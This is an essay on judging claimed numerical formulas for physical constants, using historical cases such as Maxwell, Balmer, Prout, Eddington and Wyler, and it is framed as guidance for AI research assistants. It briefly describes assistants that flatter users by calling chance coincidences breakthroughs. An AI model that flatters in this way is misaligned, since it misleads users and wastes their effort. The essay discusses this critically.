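# Teaching AI research assistants to tell spurious numerical unification from real discovery

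## Recurring constants and what a good answer must do

Physics depends on a short list of numbers that nobody can derive from a deeper theory, so physicists measure them and put the values into their equations. For about a century, physicists and amateurs have looked for formulas that produce these numbers from pure mathematics, usually from small whole numbers and π. Many formulas fit, nearly all of them by chance, but a few numerical matches in the history of science were the first sign of a real law. People now bring such formulas to AI research assistants and ask whether they have found something, so the assistant needs a way to judge.

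Suppose a user arrives with a "shell theory", in which matter consists of nested shells and each shell contributes a power of π. The theory comes with two formulas:

1/α = 4π³ + π² + π

m_p/m_e = 6π⁵

Here α is the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, and m_p/m_e is the mass of the proton divided by the mass of the electron. The first right-hand side comes to about 137.036, within roughly two parts in a million of the measured value, and the second to about 1836.12, within two parts in a hundred thousand. Because π appears in both, the user concludes that the electric force and the masses of particles come from one geometry, and that this could not be a coincidence.

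The user is invented, but people do circulate both formulas. Friedrich Lenz of Düsseldorf published the second in 1951 in a two-sentence note, which *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants* (Amir, Lemeshko and Tokieda, 2016) reprints in full.

### What the two numbers measure

The numerical values of many physical constants depend on the units people choose. The speed of light is 299,792,458 in metres per second, but some physicists use units in which it equals 1. A formula that produces 299,792,458 has therefore matched a number that depends on how people defined the metre and the second. Amir and colleagues give the example of the year, which lasts π × 10⁷ seconds to within half a percent. That match depends on the length people chose for the second.

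A dimensionless constant is a measured quantity with no units, such as a ratio of two masses, so its value is the same in every system of units. The proton, for example, is about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron whether we measure in grams or pounds. Baez (2011), in *How Many Fundamental Constants Are There?*, calls these constants the really interesting ones because their values reflect nature rather than our choice of units, so the user has at least chosen the right kind of quantity to explain.

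The fine-structure constant, α, measures how strongly electrons interact with light. If α were larger, electromagnetism would be stronger and atoms smaller. Its value depends on the energy of the process. The Particle Data Group's *Physical Constants* (2026) lists 1/137.036 at the lowest energies and about 1/128 at energies comparable to the mass of the W boson, a heavy particle that carries the weak nuclear force. A formula that gives one fixed number can only concern the low-energy limit, and its author ought to explain why that limit is special.

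No accepted theory derives the value of the fine-structure constant, α. *The fine structure constant and numerical alchemy* (Dattoli, 2010) quotes Richard Feynman calling it "a magic number that comes to us with no understanding by man". In July 2026 the astrophysicist Robi Banerjee proposed an explanation for the form of α. He argues that reducing the speed of light, Planck's constant, the electron's charge and the gravitational constant to the three basic dimensions of length, time and mass leaves a single dimensionless combination, which is α. Banerjee acknowledges in the University of Hamburg's *The Magic Number of Physics* (2026) that the value remains unexplained, and *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is the scientific consensus.

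Some physicists doubt that a neat formula for α could exist at all. One of them, Sean Carroll, explained why in *Atiyah and the Fine-Structure Constant* (2018), when the mathematician Michael Atiyah announced a derivation of α. Carroll points out that the measured α depends on every particle that can take part in quantum corrections, including the top quark, and that the electric charge follows from more basic quantities in the electroweak theory, which joins electromagnetism to the weak force. He compares the search for such a formula to looking for a fundamental formula for the average temperature in Los Angeles. He adds that he could be wrong. His argument makes every formula of this type less likely to be correct, including the shell theory's, but doesn't refute any one of them.

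The proton-to-electron mass ratio has a different status. A proton is made of quarks, and its mass depends on the quarks' masses and the energy that binds them. Uzan (2024), in *Fundamental constants*, says this makes the mass hard to relate to the basic parameters of physics. In principle, the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and all forces except gravity, determines the ratio from the measured values of its own constants. No theory yields 1836.15 without such inputs. Anyone who proposes 6π⁵ as exact must therefore explain how quark masses, binding energy and the electron's mass, which enter the theory separately, combine into a single power of π.

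Baez counts 26 unexplained numbers. Uzan lists 19, plus at least seven more if the theory has to include neutrino masses, which brings the minimum to 26 as well. The lists still differ, because Baez includes the energy density of empty space and leaves out a parameter of the strong force that Uzan counts. The totals match by accident, which shows that equal totals don't guarantee matching lists. According to Baez, most physicists would prefer the count to be zero, so the user's ambition to explain these numbers is respectable.

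### Numerology and unification

In *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology*, the statistician I. J. Good used the term "physical numerology", with no occult meaning, for proposing a formula for a measured number without an accepted explanation of why it should hold. He intended "no disparagement" by the word "numerology" and thought that several great theories had begun this way, though he also saw a great deal of bad numerology.

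On this definition, a formula can stop being numerology even though its digits stay the same. The law for the heat that a perfectly black body radiates contains the factor 40.8026..., which equals 2π⁵/15. This factor comes from an integral in Max Planck's theory of radiation, so the apparent coincidence is, as Amir and colleagues put it, a theorem. Someone who knew only the measured factor might have taken the π⁵ for a curiosity like 6π⁵. Good accordingly calls a formula correct if a good explanation for it exists, even if nobody has found it yet, and partly correct if some theory would explain why it is a good approximation.

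The shell theory goes further than numerology because the user also claims a unification, in which two apparently separate parts of nature have one cause. Real unifications leave physics with fewer free numbers. Before Newton, the acceleration of a falling stone and the length of the month were unrelated measurements. In his theory both depend on the gravitational constant times the mass of the Earth, so anyone who knows the distances can calculate the length of the month from the stone's acceleration. The same law then explained tides and comets, which nobody had used to build it.

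Grand unification, a conjecture that physicists have not confirmed, shows the pattern in an equation. Uzan writes the strengths αᵢ of the forces at energy E as

1/αᵢ(E) = 1/α_U + (bᵢ/2π) ln(m_u/E)

where α_U is one common strength, m_u is the energy at which the forces merge, and the specific model of unification dictates the numbers bᵢ. Three measured strengths go in, and there are only two free quantities to adjust. Two of the strengths fix α_U and m_u, and the third then has to come out right. If it does not, the model is wrong. A 2π appears in this equation too, and nobody treats it as evidence for anything, since π enters physics wherever a calculation runs over all directions in space or over the full cycle of a wave.

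In the user's pair of formulas, the first has the coefficients 4, 1 and 1 on the powers 3, 2 and 1 of π, and the second has the coefficient 6 on the power 5. Nothing in the first determines the 6 or the 5, so a person who knew α perfectly would learn nothing about the proton. The shell theory accounts for each number separately but lacks what *From Probability to Consilience* (2020) calls co-explanation, the extra credit an explanation earns when it leads one to expect the facts together, beyond its success with each fact. If the mass ratio had been 1,900, the user could have replaced 6π⁵ with another expression in π and kept the theory.

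A spurious unification is a claim that separate phenomena share one cause, based on numerical matches that chance and the freedom to choose a formula are enough to explain. Such a claim can be made in good faith, and its numbers can be accurate. Dattoli built a formula for α from only π and 137 that matched the measured value at the time to its last significant digit, and he stated in the abstract that it had no physical motivation. Where the agreement still seemed unsatisfactory, he improved it by changing the definition of one function in the formula.

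### Uncertainty, odds and calibration

Judging such a claim takes four ideas from statistics, all of them simple.

Standard uncertainty, or sigma, is the typical size of the error in a measured value. The Particle Data Group gives 1/α as 137.035999177(21), where the figures in parentheses are the uncertainty in the last digits, so sigma is 0.000000021. Dattoli's formula gives 137.03599971. The difference is about 25 sigma, so the formula, which once fitted perfectly, now disagrees with experiment. Good suggests calling a formula consistent with the data up to two sigma and inconsistent beyond three. Some slack is wise, because experimenters sometimes underestimate their errors. According to Uzan, two of the best recent measurements of α, one with rubidium atoms and one with caesium, differ by 5.5 sigma, so they cannot both be right to within their stated errors.

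Prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before a given piece of evidence comes in. If, for illustration, one formula in a thousand of some type reflects a real law, the prior odds for a new one are 1 to 999. Prior odds also explain why an established theory gets more credit than a stranger's formula for the same number of correct digits. Good argues against his own numerology that a numerical success is more convincing when it comes from an attractive and otherwise successful theory, because that theory started with a higher probability.

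The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. It multiplies the prior odds into the posterior odds, the odds after the evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Suppose a real law would certainly produce the match, and chance would produce one as good in 1 case out of 50. The Bayes factor is then 50, so prior odds of 1 to 999 become 50 to 999, or about 1 to 20. The probability that the law is real rises from 0.1 percent to just under 5 percent. A user who insists that chance could not produce the match is ignoring the low prior odds. The user may also have the Bayes factor wrong, since the chance of a match depends on how many formulas were available to try.

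An assistant is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to claims match how often those claims turn out to be true. If it assigns a probability of 5 percent to each of 200 different claims, about ten should eventually prove correct. If none do, or sixty do, the stated probability was wrong, even if each answer sounded sensible.

### Two ways to get the answer wrong

An assistant can endorse a numerical coincidence by telling the user that the shell theory is a breakthrough. The user may then spend months on it and write to physicists who do not reply. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) warns people in this position that far more users have been fooled than have made actual breakthroughs.

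An assistant can also dismiss a real clue. In the same post, eggsyntax argues that ideas are valid or invalid on their content, however somebody came by them, and that nobody can rule out in advance that some are real. In the 1930s, Paul Dirac noticed that some very large dimensionless ratios in physics were of similar size, and guessed that some constants change as the universe ages. Uzan says that Dirac's numerological argument was not a physical theory, but credits it with opening two fields of research. Telling Dirac to forget the numbers would have been bad advice, even though the criticism of his argument was correct.

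Duerr and Wolf (2025), in *Cosmic conundrums, common origins, and omnivorous constraints*, examine inferences that trace a striking coincidence back to a common origin. They argue that such an inference can justify further work on the hypothesis but shouldn't count as evidence that the common origin is real. An assistant can likewise put the shell theory's chances well below one percent and still name the calculation that would change that estimate.

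An assistant should not avoid all this by adopting a fixed policy of praise or scorn. Suppose two of 1,000 theories like the user's contain a real clue (again an invented figure). An assistant that praises every theory and gives each a 90 percent chance of containing one is in effect forecasting 900 discoveries. An assistant that scorns every theory and puts the chance at zero is much nearer the truth on average, which makes scorn look like rigour, but it misses the only two cases in which the answer mattered to science. No evidence could change its estimate either, because zero odds multiplied by any Bayes factor remain zero.

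A cleverer fixed policy would be to answer "0.2 percent" every time. That answer is perfectly calibrated for this crowd of 1,000 but nearly useless, because the two users with a real clue hear the same thing as everyone else. It would also be far too low for a different crowd, such as users who correctly predicted a measurement in writing before it was made, where the share of real clues is presumably much higher. The assistant therefore has to examine each case and base its stated probability on the evidence it finds.

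The examination can start with quick checks and move to more demanding ones. The assistant first identifies the formula, the measured quantity, and how many sigma separate them. Then it estimates how many formulas of similar complexity the user could have written, because one match is less surprising when there were many candidates. It weighs the result against the prior odds. If the claim still looks plausible, the assistant tests the formula on data that played no part in its construction. Matches between two purely mathematical numbers need separate handling, since a computer can calculate both to as many digits as anyone wants and measurement error can't hide a difference. After that, the assistant can decide what to tell the user. The prior odds are the hardest figure to supply, and the best source for them is the record of how earlier coincidences turned out.

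## Past numerical coincidences, true and false

Students learn about the successful coincidences together with their explanations, which makes the original evidence look stronger than it was. A fair comparison starts with what people had measured at the time and how freely the author could choose the formula, and only then looks at what happened next.

### Maxwell and the speed of light

In the 1850s physicists had two systems for measuring electric charge, one based on the force between charges at rest and the other on the magnetic effect of moving charge. The constant that converts between them has the dimensions of a speed. Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch measured it by charging a capacitor and then discharging it through a galvanometer, which responds to the magnetic effect of the current. In the form that James Clerk Maxwell later used, their result was 310,740,000 metres per second.

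That is close to the speed of light. According to Merz (1906), a historian of nineteenth-century thought, Weber doesn't seem to have attached any physical meaning to the coincidence. Weber and Gustav Kirchhoff later remarked that an electrical wave in a conductor could, under certain conditions, travel at the speed of light, but Maxwell found the physical interpretation.

In *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field* (1865), Maxwell used general equations for electricity and magnetism to show that only transverse waves can travel through a non-conducting medium, and that their speed equals the Weber–Kohlrausch constant. He then compared the constant with three values for the speed of light. Hippolyte Fizeau's was 314,858,000 metres per second, about 1.3 percent above the constant. Léon Foucault's, which Maxwell thought more accurate, was 298,000,000, about 4 percent below it. The third,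 308,000,000, came from aberration, the apparent shift in the positions of stars caused by the Earth's motion.

This match is far worse than the shell theory's. Even the agreement with Fizeau was partly luck, because both figures were too high, the electrical one by almost 4 percent and Fizeau's by 5. Maxwell could fairly say that the electrical figure fell within the spread of the optical ones. He also pointed out that the measurements were independent, since Weber and Kohlrausch had used light only to see their instruments and Foucault had used no electricity or magnetism.

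Maxwell had almost nothing to adjust when he compared the speed of light with the speed derived from Weber's electrical constant. Both quantities are speeds, so their ratio is dimensionless. Weber's convention made his constant larger by a factor of √2, and someone hunting for coincidences could have tried it with and without that factor, but Maxwell's equations determined which version to compare with light.

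Maxwell's equations also had consequences that nobody had built into them. Maxwell deduced that the square of a transparent material's refractive index should equal the product of its electric and magnetic capacities, and that electrical conductors should generally be opaque. In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz produced electromagnetic waves with electrical apparatus and showed that they behave like light. Physicists later dropped the elastic medium that Maxwell thought carried the waves, but kept the equations.

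### Balmer's hydrogen lines

Glowing hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, which appear as separate lines when a prism spreads the light out. By 1885 Anders Ångström had measured four of them very accurately. Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, looked for a common factor and found 3645.6, in units of a ten-millionth of a millimetre. Multiplying it by 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 gives the four wavelengths. These fractions show no obvious pattern, but if one writes 4/3 as 16/12 and 9/8 as 36/32, the numerators become 3², 4², 5² and 6², and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator:

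wavelength = 3645.6 × m² / (m² − 4), with m = 3, 4, 5, 6

The formula missed Ångström's values by at most one part in 40,000.

So far, Balmer's work looks much like that of the user with the shell theory. He fitted the common factor to the data, rewrote two fractions to show a pattern, and gave no reason why hydrogen should follow it. An assistant that saw only the four spectral lines would have had good reason to be cautious.

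Setting m = 7 in Balmer's formula gives a fifth line at 3969.65. Balmer knew of no such line, and he considered that the formula might not hold in general. Eduard Hagenbach, the professor who had encouraged him to take up the problem, then told him that Hermann Vogel and William Huggins had measured more hydrogen lines, some in the light of white stars. Hagenbach compared these lines with the formula himself.

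| m | Balmer's formula | Vogel | Huggins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3969.65 | 3969 | – |
| 8 | 3888.64 | 3887 | 3887.5 |
| 9 | 3834.98 | 3834 | 3834 |
| 10 | 3797.5 | 3795 | 3795 |
| 11 | 3770.2 | 3769 | 3767.5 |

The formula gives wavelengths that are slightly too long, and Balmer noted that a factor of 3645 would suit these lines better. The largest discrepancy is about 7 parts in 10,000, much larger than for the original four lines. Still, a formula with one fitted number had come within a tenth of a percent of five lines that were not used to construct it. Balmer then calculated wavelengths up to the fifteenth line and wrote that only observation could decide whether they were right. Astronomers observing the 1898 solar eclipse extended the series to as many as 29 lines, and the formula fit those too.

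Balmer also got something wrong. He suggested replacing the 4 with n², so that other values of n would give further series of lines, and he kept the same factor of 3645.6 for all of them. For n = 3 this puts the first line, with m = 4, at about 8,333. The real line is in the infrared at about 18,750. The correct general formula uses the reciprocal of the wavelength:

1/wavelength = R × (1/n² − 1/m²)

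where R is a constant. With n = 2 it reduces to Balmer's formula, and the two disagree for every other n. Balmer had found a real law for one series and generalised it incorrectly.

Bohr (1913) explained the formula 28 years later in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*. He proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can occupy only certain orbits and gives off light when it drops from one to another; m and n number the two orbits. This let him calculate the formula's constant from the electron's charge and mass and Planck's constant. He obtained 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second for a quantity measured at 3.29 × 10¹⁵, a gap of about 6 percent that uncertainty in the inputs could cover. The theory also accounted for the infrared series and implied an ultraviolet one.

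Bohr built his theory to explain Balmer's formula, which Hans Marius Hansen had shown him. Good points this out to correct a well-known textbook that says Bohr predicted the formula. Without this old piece of numerology, Bohr would have had a much less definite target.

### Prout's whole numbers

In 1815 William Prout suggested that every element's atomic weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's, and inferred that all elements consist of hydrogen. The evidence at the time was weak. As chemists measured more carefully, they found that several elements clearly did not fit, the worst being chlorine, with a weight near 35.5. Some chemists tried to save the idea by using half or a quarter of hydrogen's weight as the unit. This improved the fit but made it weaker evidence for the idea, because any number is close to a multiple of a small enough unit.

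But too many of the weights are close to whole numbers for chance to be a likely explanation. Good looked at 49 atomic weights as they stood in 1960, leaving out oxygen, whose weight was 16 by definition, and found 27 within 0.1 of an integer. If the weights fell at random, we would expect a fifth of them, or 9.8, to be that close. The probability of getting 27 or more by chance is then about 1 in 16 million. Good concludes that it would be absurd to call Prout's hypothesis right and extremely misleading to call it simply wrong.

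Good was writing long after physicists knew the answer, but the physicist Robert Strutt made a similar calculation before anyone knew it. In *On the tendency of the atomic weights to approximate to whole numbers* (1901), he put the probability that the pattern was due to chance at no more than about one in a thousand, and concluded that some modified version of Prout's law was very likely true. He did not know what the modification would be, so the calculation gave him only a reason to look for one.

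He didn't know about isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in mass. Natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with masses close to 35 and 37, in a ratio of roughly three to one, so the average is near 35.5. Individual isotopes have nearly whole-number masses because their nuclei consist of protons and neutrons, which weigh almost the same. The masses aren't exact integers, partly because protons and neutrons differ slightly in mass and partly because binding them together reduces their total mass.

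Francis Aston, who measured many of these isotopes, wrote in *Isotopes and Atomic Weights* that for more than a century chemists had treated it as an article of faith that all atoms of an element weigh the same. The only hint against this was the mixture of order and disorder among the atomic weights. The exceptions to Prout's rule were therefore as informative as the successes, and someone who explained chlorine away by shrinking the unit would have discarded evidence that atoms of the same element can differ in weight.

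### Eddington's 136 and Wyler's volumes

In 1929 Arthur Eddington, one of the most respected astronomers of his time, announced that he could obtain 1/α, the inverse of the fine-structure constant, by counting the independent entries in a symmetric 16 × 16 table of numbers. Each entry in such a table equals its mirror image across the diagonal, so only 16 × 17 / 2 = 136 entries are independent, and Eddington concluded that 1/α was exactly 136. Measurements already put it nearer to 137. He soon found a reason to add one, and from then on his theory gave exactly 137.

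The extra unit came from an energy that Eddington associated with interchanging two particles. Ian Durham finds in *Sir Arthur Eddington and the Foundations of Modern Physics* that Eddington's last book, *Fundamental Theory*, does not really derive α but treats its value as a first principle, although the theory was supposed to deduce such values. The whole number 137 differs from today's measured value of 1/α by about 1.7 million sigma.

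Eddington kept using 136 after the change. He put the number of particles in the universe at 2 × 136 × 2²⁵⁶, and he obtained the proton-to-electron mass ratio from the two solutions of the equation

10x² − 136x + (137/136)^(5/6) = 0

in which both numbers appear. One solution is 1836.34 times the other, which agreed with measurement when Eddington published it. By the time Good checked it, better measurements had left it about 5,000 sigma out.

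Eddington's admirers could point to the same few integers recurring throughout the theory, much as π does in the shell theory. Good lists the main ones as 4, 6, 10, 16, 120, 136 and 256, and shows how closely they are related. For instance, 136 is the number of independent entries in the 16 × 16 table and also equals 10² + 6². The numbers 6 and 10 are the corresponding counts for a 4 × 4 table, without and with its diagonal. A line of algebra shows that their squares must add up to 136, so the two ways of getting 136 are not separate confirmations of the theory.

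In *Oscar Klein and Gauge Theory*, David Gross describes a 1938 conference talk in which Eddington took it for granted that everyone accepted his calculation of α. The audience replied, very politely, that his whole approach contradicted ordinary quantum mechanics and relativity. Hendrik Kramers, whom the younger physicists had chosen for the job, gave the longest criticism.

Armand Wyler, a Swiss mathematician, did far better on accuracy. In 1969 he published

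α = (9 / 8π⁴) × (π⁵ / (2⁴ × 5!))^(1/4)

where 5! means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The formula gives 1/α = 137.03608. The best measured value at the time was 137.03602, with an uncertainty of 0.00021, so Wyler was within a third of a sigma. His ingredients had a respectable origin as well: they are volumes of certain many-dimensional shapes that mathematicians associate with the symmetries of Maxwell's equations.

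Physicists were interested enough that Freeman Dyson invited Wyler to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but the visit produced no physical theory. Critics objected that Wyler had given no physical reason for combining these volumes in this way. They also objected that the volumes depend on the size of the shapes. Wyler had set a radius equal to one, and the match disappears with a different radius.

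Rivals to Wyler's formula are also easy to write down. The product 2^(−19/4) × 3^(10/3) × 5^(17/4) × π^(−2) has no theory behind it, and it comes to 137.03594, which was also within one sigma of the value measured in 1969. It is now slightly closer to the measured value than Wyler's formula is, but both have failed, Wyler's by about 4,000 sigma.

### What separated the real cases from the spurious ones

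Accuracy did not separate the real discoveries from the spurious ones. Maxwell's match was good to between 1 and 4 percent, depending on the measurement of light used, and Bohr's calculated constant was 6 percent off. Eddington's original 136 was within 1 percent of the true value. Wyler's formula agreed with the measured value to better than one part in a million, and even against today's value it is more than three times as close as the shell theory's 4π³ + π² + π. The assistant should bring up Wyler's formula if the user argues that a match this good must mean something.

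Expressing the gap between prediction and measurement in sigma helps a little. It would have counted against Eddington's 136 from the start, but it would have rated Wyler's formula as an excellent match.

Freedom of choice separates the true coincidences from the false ones much better. Maxwell's equations determined which two numbers to compare before he compared them. Balmer fitted one number and was free to look for a pattern, which is a fair amount of freedom when matching four spectral lines but very little when matching 29. Eddington could move from 136 to 137 without giving up anything else in his theory. Wyler could choose among many volumes and many ways of multiplying them, and he already knew the value he had to match.

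The real cases also led to further predictions. Balmer's formula gave the wavelength of a line he had never heard of, and Maxwell's equations implied things about glass and metal that experimenters could check. Wyler's formula gave only α. Eddington's theory did give other numbers, but Good says experiment has refuted its testable predictions.

A mechanism, meaning an account of what in nature produces the match, is an unreliable test of whether a numerical coincidence is real. Maxwell had a mechanism, but Balmer didn't, and nobody supplied one until 1913, so an assistant that demanded a mechanism in 1885 would have rejected a correct law. Prout proposed a physical cause, that all elements consist of hydrogen, but it was only roughly right. Eddington had an elaborate theory behind his numbers and was wrong. Good suspects that Eddington's explanations were largely numerological despite being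 nominally based on a theory, and he says the explanation would have been far more convincing if Eddington had produced it without first knowing the observed value.

A mechanism is therefore strong evidence when it determines the number in advance, as Maxwell's did, and very weak evidence when its author can adjust it to fit any measured value. Successful predictions can make up for the lack of a mechanism. The shell theory's mechanism is adjustable, and the theory has predicted nothing so far. If its rules correctly gave the mass of another particle with no new choices, the user would be in something like Balmer's position after Hagenbach's letter.

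This reading rests on five cases that historians and physicists made famous because of how they turned out. Prout's case fits it badly. His rule gave many predictions, including one for chlorine, and many failed, so a strict referee would have rejected a hypothesis that hinted at the structure of the nucleus. Strutt's approach worked better here because he tested whether the atomic weights as a group were closer to whole numbers than chance allows, without requiring every one to fit.

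### Why the record gives no clean base rate

To set its prior odds, the assistant needs a base rate, the fraction of such formulas that turn out to be real. It can't estimate this from the five cases, because two are real, one is partly real and two are spurious, which would give the user's formula an absurdly high chance, about even, of being real.

The main problem is that nobody has counted the failures. Ramsay, the chemist who discovered several of the noble gases, told the British Association in 1897 that there had been "almost innumerable attempts" to find a formula for the atomic weights. He described one of the earliest, by Johann Döbereiner, who noticed in 1817 that strontium's weight (42.5) was exactly halfway between those of calcium (20) and barium (65). That one had some truth in it, since elements do form families. Most of the others have been forgotten. *On a general numerical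 connexion between the atomic weights* (Vincent, 1902) proposed yet another formula in a leading physics journal. The publisher put the paper online in 2009, and its website had recorded five views by June 2016. Formulas that never reached a journal have left even fewer traces.

Successes, by contrast, get retold, often by people defending a new coincidence. Eaves (2014), in *The apparent fine-tuning of the cosmological, gravitational and fine structure constants*, proposes that a ratio of about 10⁴⁰, which compares the electrical and gravitational forces between two electrons, is approximately e^(2/(3α)), where e is 2.718..., the base of natural logarithms. He says the relation would be exact if 1/α were 137.066, which is 0.02 percent above its real value. Because α is in the exponent, that difference changes the ratio by about 2 percent. The match also depends on using Planck's constant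 h to define the Planck length, a unit of length built from constants of nature. Most physicists use h divided by 2π, which would change the ratio by a factor of about six. Eaves calls the relation hypothetical and closes by noting that a numerical law for the hydrogen lines, Balmer's formula, came long before quantum mechanics. That is true, but Balmer's success is little evidence for a new formula unless we also know how many similar formulas failed.

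Good's collection of formulas for the proton-to-electron mass ratio is closer to a proper sample. Its eight formulas include Lenz's 6π⁵ and three of Good's own. Four agreed with the measurements when first announced, but better measurements have since contradicted all eight as exact formulas. Zero successes out of eight is statistically compatible with any success rate up to about 31 percent. The sample is also skewed, because it contains only formulas that Good had come across, all for one quantity.

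Publication in a good journal does little to screen out spurious formulas either. *Physical Review* printed Lenz's note, and *Nature* printed two of the other formulas. Good thinks one of these two, by R. L. Worrall, should never have been published, because it was extremely inaccurate from the start. But printing such letters does leave a public record of failures, which is needed to estimate a base rate.

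Deciding what counts as a failure is hard too. Prout's hypothesis could be classed as a success or a failure. A formula that agrees with today's measurements may be true or may fail against better ones, and even a sound formula can go unexplained for years, as Balmer's did for 28. Researchers also don't always give up a formula when new measurements contradict it. The physicist Pierre Noyes belonged to a group that tried to derive constants by counting strings of binary digits. In *A Short Introduction to Bit-String Physics*, he recalls that his colleague Frederick Parker-Rhodes's formula for the mass ratio agreed with the accepted value to within a tenth of a sigma. Then a revision of the constants moved that value by 20 sigma. Noyes writes that he was "greatly relieved", because he had thought the original agreement too good for a calculation that left out known effects such as the weak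 nuclear force. He treated the new gap as something for a fuller theory to explain. His reasoning was honest, and he says he had privately been looking for a clear contradiction with experiment so that he could drop the whole project. But this reasoning let agreement with experiment count in the formula's favor while disagreement counted little against it.

Expert judgement can stand in for the missing count, but it needs checking too. Good gave odds for a formula of his own, which hardly any author in this field does. The neutron is slightly heavier than the proton, and he proposed that the difference, as a fraction of the proton's mass, equals 136/720 times a slightly modified α. He started with a prior probability of at most 1 in 1,800 and, after seeing how well the formula fitted, arrived at odds of between 2 to 1 and 46 to 1 in its favour. At the time, the formula agreed with measurement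 to within half a sigma. The measured fraction is now 0.0013784195, and the formula gives 0.0013784133, about 15 sigma away. This failure suggests that even a prior as low as 1 in 1,800 may be too generous for a formula of this kind. It doesn't show that Good's odds were badly calibrated, since a formula with odds of 46 to 1 in its favour will still sometimes be wrong.

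## Putting the claim into a form that can be checked

An assistant can learn a lot about a formula before it needs a base rate. It starts by turning the user's claim into an equation, because it can test "1/α equals 4π³ + π² + π exactly" by calculation but not "matter consists of nested shells." It then checks whether the numbers have units, whether their recurrence follows from definitions, what energy the constant refers to, and whether the formula agrees with measurement. It checks measurement last because a match that follows from definitions will agree perfectly without being evidence for the claim.

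### Do the numbers have units?

The assistant can test this by repeating the calculation in other units. A year is about π × 10⁷ seconds, but it is also 525,960 minutes or 8,766 hours, and neither number resembles π. Amir and colleagues point out that √10 × 10⁷ is even closer to the number of seconds in a year, which weakens any explanation a user might base on the roundness of the Earth's orbit. They also note that 42 days last exactly 10! seconds (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 10), so even an exact match can come from the way people divided up the day.

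In 1931 three young physicists, Guido Beck, Hans Bethe and Wolfgang Riezler, used a match of this kind to make fun of Eddington. Appell (2012), in *making fun of arthur eddington*, reprints their note in English. Eddington had given each electron 1/α degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. The note argues that cooling a crystal to absolute zero freezes all of these except the electron's motion in its orbit. Each electron comes with a proton that has just as many degrees of freedom, so 2/α − 1 of them have to go, and the temperature of absolute zero must be

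T₀ = −(2/α − 1) degrees

Putting in −273 gives 1/α = 137. The authors add that the result does not depend on the type of crystal.

The note appeared in *Naturwissenschaften*, a leading scientific journal. Gross says in *On the Calculation of the Fine-Structure Constant* that the note slipped past the referees. The editor later told readers that the authors had not meant it seriously and had wanted to characterise a class of papers "based on spurious numerical arguments".

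Changing the units shows that the formula's result depends on using Celsius. Absolute zero is −273 only in degrees Celsius, a scale based on the freezing and boiling points of water. In Fahrenheit it is −459.67, and the same formula gives 1/α = 230. In kelvin it is zero, and the formula gives 1/α = 1/2. The equation also has degrees on one side and a pure number on the other, and changing the scale cannot fix this mismatch.

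Dividing one mass by another removes the units, but the choice of which mass to divide by can be arbitrary. Chekanov and Kjellerstrand (2025), in *Discovering the underlying analytic structure within Standard Model constants using artificial intelligence*, had a program search for formulas that connect the constants of particle physics. They divided every mass by that of the ρ(770) meson, a short-lived particle, largely because this brought the values into a range that suited the program. One resulting formula equates an angle that describes how quarks mix, about 1.147, with half the rescaled mass of the tau, a heavy relative of the electron. If we divide by the electron's mass instead, the tau's mass becomes about 3,477 and the formula fails. Chekanov and Kjellerstrand acknowledge that their choice is somewhat arbitrary and report that only about 10 percent of their relations still have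 consistent units when the original masses are put back.

The shell theory passes this check because α needs no reference mass and the user's other number compares two particles the theory is supposed to explain.

### Is the recurrence built in?

Two quantities can contain the same number because people calculate both from the same input. Suppose the user finds three lengths connected with the electron and presents them as three nested shells. NIST's *Fundamental Physical Constants*, the US standards agency's list of recommended values, gives them in metres:

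- classical electron radius, r_e: 2.81794 × 10⁻¹⁵
- reduced Compton wavelength, ƛ: 3.86159 × 10⁻¹³
- Bohr radius, a₀: 5.29177 × 10⁻¹¹

Each length is 137.036 times the one before. This looks like striking support for the shells until the assistant writes out the definitions. Here e and m_e are the electron's charge and mass, c is the speed of light, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and ε₀ is the electric constant:

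α = e² / (4πε₀ħc)

r_e = e² / (4πε₀m_ec²)

ƛ = ħ / (m_ec)

a₀ = 4πε₀ħ² / (m_ee²)

Dividing each length by the next one up gives

r_e / ƛ = [e² / (4πε₀m_ec²)] × [m_ec / ħ] = e² / (4πε₀ħc) = α

ƛ / a₀ = [ħ / (m_ec)] × [m_ee² / (4πε₀ħ²)] = e² / (4πε₀ħc) = α

In both ratios, the electron's mass cancels and leaves α. If α were 1/50, both ratios would be 50. *The 1986 CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (Cohen and Taylor, 1987) lists the two shorter lengths in its table as αa₀ and α²a₀. It was a real discovery that hydrogen atoms are about as large as a₀, but the repeated 137 adds nothing to it. Anyone who combines e, ħ, c and ε₀ until the units cancel will end up with α or a power of it. Banerjee's argument about the form of α, which the University of Hamburg reported, works in much the same way.

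The definition of a unit can also put π into a measurement. The magnetic constant μ₀ relates electric currents to the magnetic fields they produce. In Cohen and Taylor's table, μ₀ is exactly 4π × 10⁻⁷ in standard units, because the definition of the ampere fixed it at that value. The ampere got a new definition in 2019, chosen to keep its size almost unchanged, so μ₀ is now a measured quantity but is still very close to its old value. The Particle Data Group (2025) gives it as 4π × 10⁻⁷ multiplied by 0.99999999987(16), which is within one sigma of the old value and some 17,000 times closer a match than the shell theory's formula for α.

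Shared inputs are harder to spot in a long theory. Shemi-zadeh, in *Coincidence of large numbers, exact value of cosmological parameters*, finds 1/α in the logarithms of several enormous ratios. One ratio is ω₀/H₀, where H₀ is the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands, and ω₀ is a very high frequency built from constants of nature. Another uses the cosmological constant Λ, which describes the energy of empty space. But the values of Λ in the paper come from H₀ and from Ω_Λ, the share of the universe's critical density that this energy makes up. Substituting them gives

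ln √(2 / Λr₀²) = ln(ω₀/H₀) + ½ ln(2 / 3Ω_Λ)

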